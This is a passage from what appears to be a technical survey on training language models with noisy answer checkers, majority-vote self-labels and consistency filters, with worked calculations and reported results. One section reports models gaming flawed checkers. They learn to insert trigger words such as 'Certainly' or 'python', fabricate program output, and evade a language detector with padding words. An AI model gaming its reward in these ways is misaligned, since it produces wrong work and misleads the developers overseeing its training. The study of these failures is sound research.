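How much these errors matter depends on the training method. Consider reinforcement learning first, with a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Assume that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A correct answer then earns T on average, a wrong one earns F, and the average over all samples is pT + (1 − p)F. Subtracting this average gives

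correct sample: T − pT − (1 − p)F = (1 − p)(T − F)

wrong sample: F − pT − (1 − p)F = −p(T − F)

A perfect checker would give 1 − p and −p, so the errors multiply both values by T − F. Let g₁ be the average direction of change that makes a correct sample more probable, and g₀ the same for a wrong sample. Correct samples have weight p and wrong ones have weight 1 − p, so the expected update is

p(1 − p)(T − F)(g₁ − g₀)

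A checker's errors make the average training update smaller but don't change its direction, as long as the share of correct answers it accepts (T) is greater than the share of wrong answers it accepts (F). If T − F is 0.5, the average update is half as large as it would be with an error-free checker. If T equals F, the model learns nothing on average, and if T is less than F, training favours wrong answers.

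*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding result for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also divides the rewards by their standard deviation σ. The gap between correct and wrong samples is then (T − F)/σ. In the paper's idealized model, any checker with T above F eventually eliminates wrong answers, provided the model being trained sometimes produces a correct one. Noise affects how long this takes but not the final accuracy.

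A model that perfectly fits a fixed set of accepted samples is wrong as often as those samples are, so its accuracy equals the filter's precision. For example, if 30% of the generated samples are correct (p = 0.30) and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones (T = 0.9) and 5% of the wrong ones (F = 0.05), the model's accuracy is 88.5%. More passes over the same data cannot raise it, because the data includes the wrong answers that the checker accepted.

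A checker's errors therefore affect the two methods differently. Suppose one checker rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, while another accepts every correct answer and 14% of wrong ones. T − F is 0.86 for both, so the expected update in mean-centred reinforcement learning is the same. But on hard problems where only 5% of the model's answers are correct (p = 0.05), filtering with the first checker gives a training set that is 100% correct, while filtering with the second gives one that is 27% correct.

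### Why errors that follow a rule are worse

The derivation fails if errors depend on something in the answer that the model can change. Suppose a checker accepts any answer containing a certain word, right or wrong, and 1% of the model's answers contain it. F is about 0.01, so T − F looks excellent. But training rewards answers with the word, so the word becomes more common and F rises. Once every answer contains it, all answers get the same reward and the model can learn nothing more from the rewards.

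*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. The table gives the study's accuracy figures as Gupta and Joshi report them. Training with the perfect checker reached 85.6% accuracy.

| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors on 20% or 50% of correct or of wrong answers | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
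| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | Slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers within a relative tolerance | Accuracy stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy ends at 0.6% |

The two words had such different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. The model put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working, but with "python" it wrote code for the sum and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measured this association by averaging the true centred reward over all answers containing a trigger. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear during training.

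When the researchers halved the tolerance range so that it lay entirely above or below the true answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the model performed worse by the end of training than it did with the full range. The one-sided range probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Wrong rejections were easier to overcome than wrong acceptances. One checker rejected every answer in English, so it initially rejected nearly all correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. This works only if the model has another way to write a correct answer. If the checker rejects everything on a given topic, the model can't learn that topic from it.

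### Where the noise experiments disagree

Zhu and Kang dispute reports from several studies that training tolerates a lot of random noise. They found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong gold labels in an earlier dataset had to be excluded, mainly because they were correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels that really were wrong, taken from the model's own mistakes. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong.

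The conclusions differ more than the measured losses do. In a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a similar model's score on the 500 competition problems from 75.9% to 72.0%. With Zhu and Kang's best methods, scores on the same test fell by a little over 3 points when 50% of the labels were wrong. This comparison is rough because the models and training methods differed, but it suggests that the papers are partly using "robust" and "destructive" for losses of similar size.

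There is still more reason to worry about wrong keys, because the checker then rejects every correct answer to the question and accepts one particular wrong one. If the model ever gives that answer, T − F is negative for that question, even if the average over all questions is high. Zhu and Kang also tested a correction that adjusts the rewards for known error rates, and it did not help.

Experiments with leaky unit tests, which let some wrong programs through, disagree more sharply. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) added programming problems with such tests to the training data, and test accuracy dropped suddenly partway through training. But when Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained on the original MBPP tests, the leaks inflated the training reward by 8.4 points and changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. Zhang attributes this to the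 tests still accepting correct programs more often than wrong ones, though nearly half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. The datasets differed, and neither result shows how leaky a test suite can be before training breaks down.

It is also unclear whether wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections when T − F is the same. Rad and colleagues' theory treats them alike. In Gupta and Joshi's code experiment at T − F = 0.3, accuracy was 14.6% when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0% when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8% without noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested a larger grid of error rates in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. The peak reward was 0.878 with 50% wrong acceptances and 5% wrong rejections, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. They used a single random seed and say their results do not establish a general preference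 for either kind of error.

The effect of noisy rewards also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with completely random rewards, still gained 21.4 points on the 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems before, or training may have strengthened habits it already had. Improvement in a Qwen model despite noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were good enough. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used Qwen models. Nearly all of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they provide little direct evidence about fine-tuning on accepted samples.

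### What the remedies achieve

Some wrong rejections are easy to fix. Removing a trailing full stop before the comparison takes one line of code. When rules can't match an answer, developers can have a language model recheck the rejection. Huang and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and average accuracy after training rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their own small checker, which added 2.6 and 2.8 points for two models and took 6% more time.

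The second result is less general than it looks. Xu and colleagues chose training problems on which the rule-based checker was known to have rejected correct answers, and one of their four tests contained only problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the gains averaged only 0.2 and 1.6 points.

A second checker can also harm a filter used for fine-tuning. Suppose the rules accept 86% of correct answers (T = 0.86) and 0.5% of wrong ones (F = 0.005), and that of the answers they reject, the second checker accepts half of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Together they have T = 0.93 and F = 0.055. T − F rises slightly, from 0.855 to 0.875, which helps reinforcement learning. But on problems that the model answers correctly 5% of the time (p = 0.05), the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 90% to 47%. It may be safer to use the second checker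 only on problems that the model usually solves.

For code, the obvious remedy is to add tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), a paper on an early system for programming contests, describes generating new tests by altering existing inputs and then filtering the problems. It estimates that these two steps cut the rate of wrongly accepted programs from 62% to 4%.

Adding tests also raises the chance of rejecting a correct program. If each new test has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, a suite of 50 has a 39% chance of containing at least one faulty test, and when programs must pass every test, one faulty test is enough to reject correct ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), some generated suites caught wrong programs while rejecting almost no correct ones. Others rejected most correct programs because the tests ran too slowly or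 used inputs outside the specification. The developers ran known-correct programs on the new tests and removed a limited number of tests that many of these programs failed.

Combining the results of many tests by majority vote reduces the damage from a single faulty test. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) compares tests from an 8-billion-parameter model with tests from a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's tests were worse individually but better in groups of 100, possibly because they were more varied.

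Developers can also repair just the worst test suites. Zhang found that 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict which tasks had tests that would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

Checking the reasoning step by step is meant to catch lucky guesses and flawed rationales, which better answer comparison cannot detect. Its benefits are less well established. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model that scores reasoning steps supplied the whole reward, accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Accuracy did not collapse when the step scorer was used only on problems where every attempt had failed the answer check, but this leaves flawed rationales behind correct answers unchecked.

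Developers may not notice that they need any of these remedies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, so someone has to audit a sample of accepted answers with a more reliable check. Egashira and colleagues tried a simple version of this by using the perfect checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

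## Majority voting when no answer key exists

When there is no gold label, the most frequent answer among the model's sampled solutions can be used instead. If that answer is right, keeping the solutions that agree with it has the same effect as using an answer checker. If it is wrong, the effect is the same as checking against a wrong entry in an answer key, and the solutions kept contain the mistake the model is most likely to make.

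### The procedure and its first uses

One round runs as follows:

1. The current model writes n solutions to each problem, at a temperature high enough for the answers to differ.
2. A program extracts the final answers and groups those that match.
3. The answer of the largest group becomes the label. The *agreement share* is the size of that group divided by n.
4. The developers drop the problem if its agreement share is below a threshold.
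5. They train the model on the rationales in the largest group.

Researchers first used voting to answer questions, without training the model further. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method, called *self-consistency*, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 solutions per problem and returned the most frequent answer, reasoning that different sound arguments lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. For PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, accuracy on the GSM8K math word problems rose from 56.5% with one solution to 74.4% with the vote.

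Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, then used majority voting to select training data for PaLM. The model wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and the researchers kept those that reached the most common answer, without using the gold labels. Questions with stronger agreement therefore supplied more training examples. After training, PaLM scored 82.1% on GSM8K with a vote and 73.5% with a single solution, which was almost as high as its score with a vote before training.

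Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SeRL* that training on votes lets a model reach in one attempt the accuracy that previously required a vote. If so, one round of training can raise the model's accuracy on the training problems no higher than the vote's accuracy before training.

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) paired a solution that reached the most frequent answer to each problem with one that reached the least frequent, and trained the model to make the first more probable relative to the second. They dropped problems where the top answer had too few votes and weighted each remaining pair by the difference in votes, so near-ties had little influence. Two rounds of training without gold labels raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.2% to 63.9%. On hard problems, the correct answer may be the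 rarest one, in which case training on the pair makes the model less likely to produce it.

### Five voters

Suppose a model answers each problem five times, each sample is independently right with probability 0.6, and all wrong samples for a problem give the same answer. The chances of exactly three, four and five correct samples are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so a simple majority is right 68.3% of the time.

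A filter can instead require at least four of the five votes to agree. The correct answer gets at least four votes on 33.7% of problems, and the wrong one does on 8.7%. The filter therefore keeps 42.4% of the problems, and 79.5% of the labels it keeps are right (33.7/42.4). The table gives the same calculation for a less accurate model and for wrong answers that never coincide, and counts a five-way tie as a failure.

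| Each sample is right | Wrong answers | Most frequent answer is right | Problems with four of five agreeing | Precision of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All the same | 68.3% | 42.4% | 79.5% |
| 40% | All the same | 31.7% | 42.4% | 20.5% |
| 60% | All different | 91.3% | 33.7% | 100% |
| 40% | All different | 66.3% | 8.7% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the filter keeps exactly the same share of problems, but precision drops from 79.5% to 20.5%. The reason is that the two answers have swapped roles. With one rival answer, the odds that the winner of an a-to-b vote is correct are

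(p / (1 − p))^(a − b)

where p is the probability that a single sample is right. For a four-to-one vote, the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1 in favour, when p is 0.6. When p is 0.4, they are 3.4 to 1 against. A bigger lead makes the label more reliable if p is above one half and less reliable if it is below. Raising the threshold from four votes to five lifts precision to 88.4% in the first row and lowers it to 11.6% in the second.

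Agreement shares have the same distribution in both rows, so they cannot be used to tell which row a problem belongs to. If a training set contained equal numbers of both kinds of problem, the filter would keep 42.4% of each kind, and half of the labels it kept would be wrong.

### What more samples settle

As the number of samples grows, the most frequent answer comes to match the one the model is most likely to give. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, between a correct answer and a wrong one, the probability that the more likely answer wins the vote approaches 1 as samples are added. If the five-voter example with p = 0.6 is expanded to 25 voters, the majority is right 84.6% of the time, and with 101 voters it is right about 98% of the time. With p = 0.4, the same increases lower the majority's accuracy to 15.4% and then to about 2%.

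Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. One is a bias, where the model's most probable answer is wrong. The other is sampling noise, where the winner in the sample isn't the most probable answer. With two possible answers and m samples, the chance of the second error is at most

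exp(−2m(p − 1/2)²)

At p = 0.6, the bound guarantees a chance below 5% with about 150 samples. At p = 0.51, the same guarantee requires about 15,000, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between p and one half. Fewer samples often suffice because the bound is conservative. Taking more samples does not reduce the bias, however, and Wang and colleagues note that developers generally cannot detect it without outside information, since a model's samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer.

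When a set mixes easy and hard problems, voting can raise accuracy on some and lower it on others. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, cites work by Chen and colleagues in which vote accuracy first rises with the number of samples and then falls. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.45, again with a single rival answer. One sample is right 67.5% of the time and a vote of five is right 69.9% of the time, because accuracy rises quickly on the easy problems and falls slowly on the hard ones. As the number of samples grows without limit, overall accuracy falls toward 50%, because the vote gets nearly every easy problem right and nearly every hard one wrong.

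The last two rows of the table show why wrong answers do less harm when they are scattered. The correct answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other single answer. A model that is right 40% of the time can therefore still produce good labels if its mistakes all differ. Arithmetic slips in a long calculation often lead to different wrong answers. But a common misreading of the question leads many samples to the same wrong answer, and then the vote fails.

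### How often the vote is wrong on harder problems

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports vote accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems. From easiest to hardest, they are MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized for mathematics.

| Problems | One sample is right | Vote of 16 is right | Vote of 16 is wrong |
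|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 80.8% |

Majority voting is far more accurate than a single sample on all three sets, so many of this model's mistakes must be spread across different wrong answers. Even so, if a developer trained on every majority answer for AIME, four of every five labels would be wrong.

These rates depend on both the model and the problems. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), three stronger open models answered 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. The majority vote among 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time on average. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no rule for choosing among the samples could have found the right label, because none of them contained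 it.

Majority voting does much worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Voting raised average accuracy only from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. On 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, the vote was less likely to be right than a single sample. The average still rose because the gains were larger than the losses. If a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and a wrong one more often, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 20 points. If the right answer is the most common one and appears 45% of the time, voting can raise accuracy by up to 55 points.

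Strong agreement helped one model's labels and not the other's:

| Agreement share | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Vote is right | Llama-3-8B: questions | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

A 75% threshold would keep 30% of the questions for Qwen, and nearly half of their labels would be wrong. For Llama, it would keep 18%, with precision slightly below that of the unfiltered vote. That drop means little, since one more correct label among the 35 kept would erase it, but discarding the other 163 questions would bring no visible improvement.

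Bahuguna does not explain why the agreement share failed. The five-voter formula explains part of it. On questions where the model favours a wrong answer, strong agreement is evidence against the label, and if such questions are common enough, they cancel the benefit on the others. The test format probably contributes too. With only three wrong options, wrong answers are more likely to match, and the question writers chose wrong options that look plausible. Llama's accuracy was also close to the 25% it would get by guessing. The results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering, which the study could not evaluate.

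### Votes from different models

More samples cannot help when a model favours a wrong answer, but a separately trained model may favour a different one.

Suppose model A gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and wrong answer X 60% of the time, while model B gives the right answer 40% of the time and wrong answer Y 60% of the time. With many samples, a vote within either model picks the wrong answer. If equal numbers of samples from both models are pooled, the right answer wins with 40% of the votes, against 30% each for X and Y, although neither model has become more accurate. If both models favour X, pooling changes nothing. Lee and colleagues relied on differences between models' errors when they took votes across five separately trained models on multiplication.

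The evidence that such differences help is weaker for large language models. Bahuguna cites a study of financial questions by Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both gave consistent but wrong answers to the same questions 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The 15 models tested on Colombian law also tended to choose the same wrong options.

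Ma and Zhang tested a limited form of pooling. They started with the majority answer among 16 samples from one model, then replaced it if enough of a second model's eight samples agreed on a different answer. They tried thresholds of five, six, seven and eight. When the second model was more accurate, the five-vote rule corrected many errors. But when the first model was the weakest of the three tested, a plain vote among the second model's eight samples was more accurate than the combination at every threshold. Combining the two stronger models gave no clear improvement over the better one alone. A developer with a stronger model is therefore probably better off using only that model's votes. The experiment doesn't rule out gains from pooling models of similar accuracy, since it gave one model's answer priority instead of counting all votes equally.

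Extra samples from the first model almost never changed the answer under the same rule, and they never changed it when at least seven of the eight votes agreed.

### Giving more votes to answers that a program confirms

Running code provides evidence from outside the model's own distribution. Liao and colleagues used it in test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on unlabelled test problems and rewards each answer that matches the model's own majority vote. For each sampled solution, a second language model, instructed to work from the problem rather than trust the solution, writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as ω votes instead of one.

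For example, suppose eight of 16 samples give the same wrong answer and no program confirms it. Four samples give the right answer, and programs confirm two of them. With ω = 5, the right answer gets 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 votes and beats the wrong answer, which gets eight. Setting ω to 1 gives an ordinary vote. With a very large ω, unconfirmed solutions effectively count only when no solution is confirmed.

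A moderate weight worked best because the check is unreliable. It accepted some wrong solutions and missed many correct ones. For three of the models, it accepted only 41% to 59% of correct solutions, so discarding every solution it didn't accept would lose about half of the correct ones.

The effect on the labels was small. For the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and 16 samples, weighting raised vote accuracy from 65.0% to 65.5% on MATH-500, from 49.4% to 51.5% on AMC and from 19.2% to 20.8% on AIME. Liao and colleagues also report that the check changed the majority answer on 12.9% of MATH-500 problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and 5.4% of AIME problems. If the two sets of figures are comparable, most changes on MATH-500 brought no net gain, because they either replaced one wrong answer with another or spoiled nearly as many labels as they corrected. The check also changed the smallest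 share of answers on AIME, where the vote was wrong most often.

Training with the weighted vote still gave better models. The mathematics model reached 20.8% on AIME, compared with 15.8% after training with ordinary votes, and the weighted version scored higher in all 15 comparisons across five models and three tests. Several of these gains were smaller than the variation between runs. A larger gain came on puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, which the second model translated into logical constraints for a solver. Training with weighted votes raised its accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while training with ordinary votes lowered it to 48.6%.

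Checking an answer by running a program helps only if the program computes the answer independently. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote the programs, they often just printed the proposed answer, so running them confirmed it whether or not it was correct. A model trained with these checks scored 32.0% on MATH-500, compared with 34.6% for one trained with ordinary majority votes.

Ma and Zhang found a similarly modest benefit without training. They had the model that cast the original votes also write eight programs per problem, and they replaced the majority answer if enough of the programs' outputs agreed on a different one. Requiring five matching outputs corrected 2.81 wrong answers per 100 cases but made 0.67 correct answers wrong. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and made no correct answers wrong. The programs often failed to produce a usable output, which limited how many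 errors they could correct.

### Votes compared with other rewards

Fang and colleagues compared majority voting with other signals that need no answer key. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generate 16 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, then used cosine similarity to measure how closely each signal matched the rewards computed from gold labels. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of rewards follow the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

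| Reward | Cosine similarity to gold rewards | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Entropy-based reward | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Model's own score for each solution | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Reward model trained on judgements against written principles | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The entropy-based reward is similar to the vote. Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is. Fang and colleagues tested a method that groups answers by meaning and rewards each in proportion to the size of its group, which He and colleagues describe as a soft majority vote. An answer shared by four of 16 samples gets a quarter of the full reward, whereas an ordinary vote gives it all or nothing. The second-place result in this comparison is therefore stronger evidence for agreement as a signal than for confidence.

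Confidence in individual words seems to be less useful. Bahuguna averaged the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's next-word predictions over whole solutions. The average mostly reflected the surrounding prose, because solutions were about 600 tokens long and the answer is a single token. Measuring confidence at the answer didn't help either. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the median ratio between the probability of that sample's answer and that of the next-best option was at least 780 million to one. Confidence was slightly higher for correct samples than for wrong ones across all questions, but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which is the comparison needed for voting.

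The low ranking of the model's own scores depends partly on which model is used. The same 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions and scored them on a five-point scale. Scores from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed better with the gold rewards, although majority voting still did better. MATH-500 also suits voting, since Llama already solved 47.6% of it in a single attempt.

In reinforcement learning, majority voting worked about as well as an answer key. After one round on the MATH training problems, Llama scored 49.8% on MATH-500 with votes and 49.7% with the key, while Qwen scored 75.4% with votes and 74.8% with the key. When the majority is wrong, training reinforces the wrong answer, but the problems with correct majorities seem to have outweighed this effect.

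Fine-tuning Llama on the agreeing solutions, however, lowered its accuracy on four of five tests, including a drop from 47.6% to 44.6% on MATH-500. Wrong labels cannot explain that drop, because fine-tuning on solutions with correct answers also gave 44.6%. They may have contributed to the drop on college mathematics, where accuracy fell from 35.2% to 33.0% with correct solutions and to 30.5% with majority ones. Huang, Gu and colleagues had seen large gains from nearly the same procedure with PaLM in 2022, but that model had far less prior training on written solutions than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

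Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also call for different agreement thresholds. In reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from a problem when all its samples agree, because they all receive the same reward. Fang and colleagues therefore kept only problems with agreement between 20% and 80%, which excludes the labels considered most reliable for fine-tuning. The choice of threshold matters more when the model keeps training on its own votes, because correct answers can then disappear completely from its samples, as *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents.

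### Answers that cannot be matched

Majority voting requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Many general tasks have no suitable rule for extracting and comparing answers, as He and colleagues note. Two good essays or summaries will almost never match, so there are no repeated answers to count. A proof has a known conclusion, and every attempt will end with it, so voting on the conclusion can't show whether the argument is valid. Fang and colleagues name writing and proofs as the two cases where their method may not apply.

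Majority voting can fail on problems with several valid answers, even when answers are easy to compare, because the correct votes are split. If a Sudoku has three solutions and the model finds each equally often, each gets a third of the correct votes, so a wrong answer can win by getting more votes than any one solution. Correct votes can also be split on a problem with one answer if the comparison treats equivalent forms as different. Suppose six of ten samples are correct, three written as 1/2 and three as 0.5, and the other four agree on a wrong answer. A program that compares strings will choose the wrong answer by four votes to three.

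Some tasks can be adapted for majority voting with a little work. Developers can run programs on the same inputs and group them by output. They can also ask a language model which answers mean the same thing, though this adds that model's errors. Fang and colleagues suggest rewriting questions as multiple choice, which solves the matching problem. However, it removes much of the protection that scattered mistakes provide, because a question with four options has only three possible wrong answers.

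## Consistency checks that change the question or the prompt

A majority vote samples the same prompt many times, so if the wording misleads the model, additional samples will repeat the mistake. A consistency check changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the phrasing of the question or the length of the solution, and rejects the self-label if the answer changes.

Consistency checks come from earlier work on training with unlabelled data. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes *consistency regularisation*, in which developers penalise a model during training if its predictions differ between altered versions of the same input. A filter instead discards a label when the predictions differ.

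Suppose a model labels 100 questions with four options each. It knows the answers to 60 and guesses at random on 20. A misleading phrase makes it choose a wrong option on 10, and a misconception does so on the other 10, however the question is phrased. One filter has the model answer each question a second time and keeps the label if the two answers match. A stricter filter also requires the same answer to a paraphrase. On average, they keep:

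| | All labels | Second attempt matches | Second attempt and paraphrase match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 20 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Errors caused by wording | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Misconceptions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 65% | 72% | 85% |

The second attempt removes most guesses, but only the paraphrase exposes errors caused by the wording. More paraphrases would remove the remaining guesses but not the misconceptions, so precision could never exceed 86%.

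### Solving the question again

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, used both of these checks on questions that the model had written itself. The model receives only a topic, such as "Abstract Algebra", and writes a question, a rationale and a candidate answer. The filter then works as follows:

1. The model solves the question in a fresh context, without seeing its rationale or candidate answer.
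2. It paraphrases the question, with an instruction to preserve the meaning, and solves the paraphrase.
3. The filter rejects the sample unless both new answers match the candidate.
4. The *student*, the copy of the model in training, answers the original question several times. If every answer matches the candidate, the filter discards the sample because the student has little to learn from it. Sick and colleagues call this step the *consensus gate*.

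The fresh context matters because a model that writes a question and its answer together can give a confident answer to a flawed question.

The consensus gate favours difficult questions and may lower precision. In the example with 100 questions, a student that behaved like the labelling model would repeat both the known answers and the misconceptions every time, so the gate would remove them all. The few labels left would be almost all guesses, three quarters of them wrong. Real models are less consistent than this, but the gate still tends to remove the labels most likely to be correct.

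The training method makes wrong labels less harmful. A *teacher*, whose weights are a running average of the student's, receives the rationale and candidate answer as a hint. Without the hint, the student writes its own solution and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In one experiment, Sick and colleagues turned off the filters and replaced 75% of the candidate answers with wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 42.7% to 40.8%. With ordinary fine-tuning on the generated answers, it fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, below the untrained model's 37.5%. Most of the wrong hints probably had little effect on the teacher, since training without any hint reached a similar 40.6%.

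The filters still raised accuracy, from 42.7% without them to 45.4% with the fresh-context and paraphrase checks, and to 47.7% with the consensus gate added. These scores are for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, answering without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, the full method raised its accuracy only from 69.9% to 71.1%. Sick and colleagues do not report how many samples passed the filters or how many of the accepted labels were correct.

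For questions about images, they check the answer on copies with altered colours, scale or cropping. They don't use mirror images, because flipping a picture changes the correct answer to a question about left and right.

### Votes across different wordings

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) takes a vote across prompts on classification tasks. It presents the same input and label options in several differently worded templates, and the model's most probable label under each template counts as one vote. A label with more than half the votes becomes the training target for every template. If no label has a majority, as when five votes split two, two and one, there is no target.

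*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied a related idea to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A larger outside model, Qwen3-32B, rephrased each question, and the model in training answered each version eight times. The majority answer to the rephrased question became the label for the answers to the original, and vice versa. The method does not filter out any questions.

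Exchanging majority labels between a question and its rephrased version makes a difference only when the two majorities disagree. Suppose the model gives five 12s and three 15s on the original question, and six 15s and two 12s on the rephrased version. The exchange rewards the three 15s on the original and the two 12s on the rephrased version. If 15 is correct, the original gets the right label and the rephrased version gets the wrong one. Ordinary voting would do the reverse, so the exchange doesn't change the total number of correct labels for a given model. Its advantage is that a model can no longer earn a reward just by repeating the same answer to one wording.

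Zhang and colleagues also trained on both versions of each question with ordinary votes, which separates the effect of the exchange from that of the extra questions. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests after training on the MATH problems.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, original questions only | 58.6% | 38.8% |
| Votes, original and rephrased questions | 59.8% | 40.0% |
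| Exchanged votes | 60.3% | 40.9% |
| Gold labels | 60.3% | 39.7% |

More than half of the improvement over ordinary voting came from adding the rephrased questions to the training set. The exchange added another 0.5 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. On another problem set, DAPO-14k, accuracy still collapsed during training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the MATH problems allow more varied rephrasing, and note that the labels may depend on how well the outside model rephrases.

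Self-training can also compare a new label with earlier labels for the same example. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that judges which of two answers is better. It scores a vote for one answer as −1 and a vote for the other as +1, then adds the average of the current votes to the average of the labels from earlier rounds. The sign of the sum gives the new label. If the current average is −0.2 and the past average is 0.5, the sum is 0.3, so the new label is +1 even though the current votes favor the answer scored −1.

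An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 72.2% accuracy on five tests with this rule and 71.7% with ordinary votes. The rule makes labels more stable, but it also makes early mistakes harder to correct. If every earlier label favoured the wrong answer, even a unanimous vote for the right one would only bring the sum to zero and leave the pair unlabelled in that round.

### Recovering the question from the answer

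A *cycle-consistency* check shows the model only a solution and has it infer the question. If the inferred question differs from the original, the solution probably answers something else. Suppose the original question is about the probability that certain people sit apart at a circular table. If the solution places them in a straight row, the inferred question will probably mention a row, and the filter will reject the solution. But a solution that uses a circular table and then miscounts the arrangements will pass. Many solutions that begin by restating the question will also pass, even if the rest is wrong.

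*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) compares the original and recovered texts by converting both into numerical vectors and measuring the distance between them. It groups similar examples and drops the 5% of each group with the largest distances. The filter therefore keeps about 95% of the examples, however many labels are wrong. If 30% of the labels were wrong and the filter dropped only wrong ones, about 26% of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

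Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, combined cycle consistency with two direct judgements of the solution. They used questions from a public dataset and ignored the answers supplied with it. In the main version, the model writes eight solutions per question and then checks each in three stages:

1. *Cycle consistency.* The model infers a question from the solution and decides whether it asks about the same core problem as the original.
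2. *Factual check.* The model looks for false claims, calculation errors and faulty logic. The prompt tells it to lean towards accepting statements when unsure.
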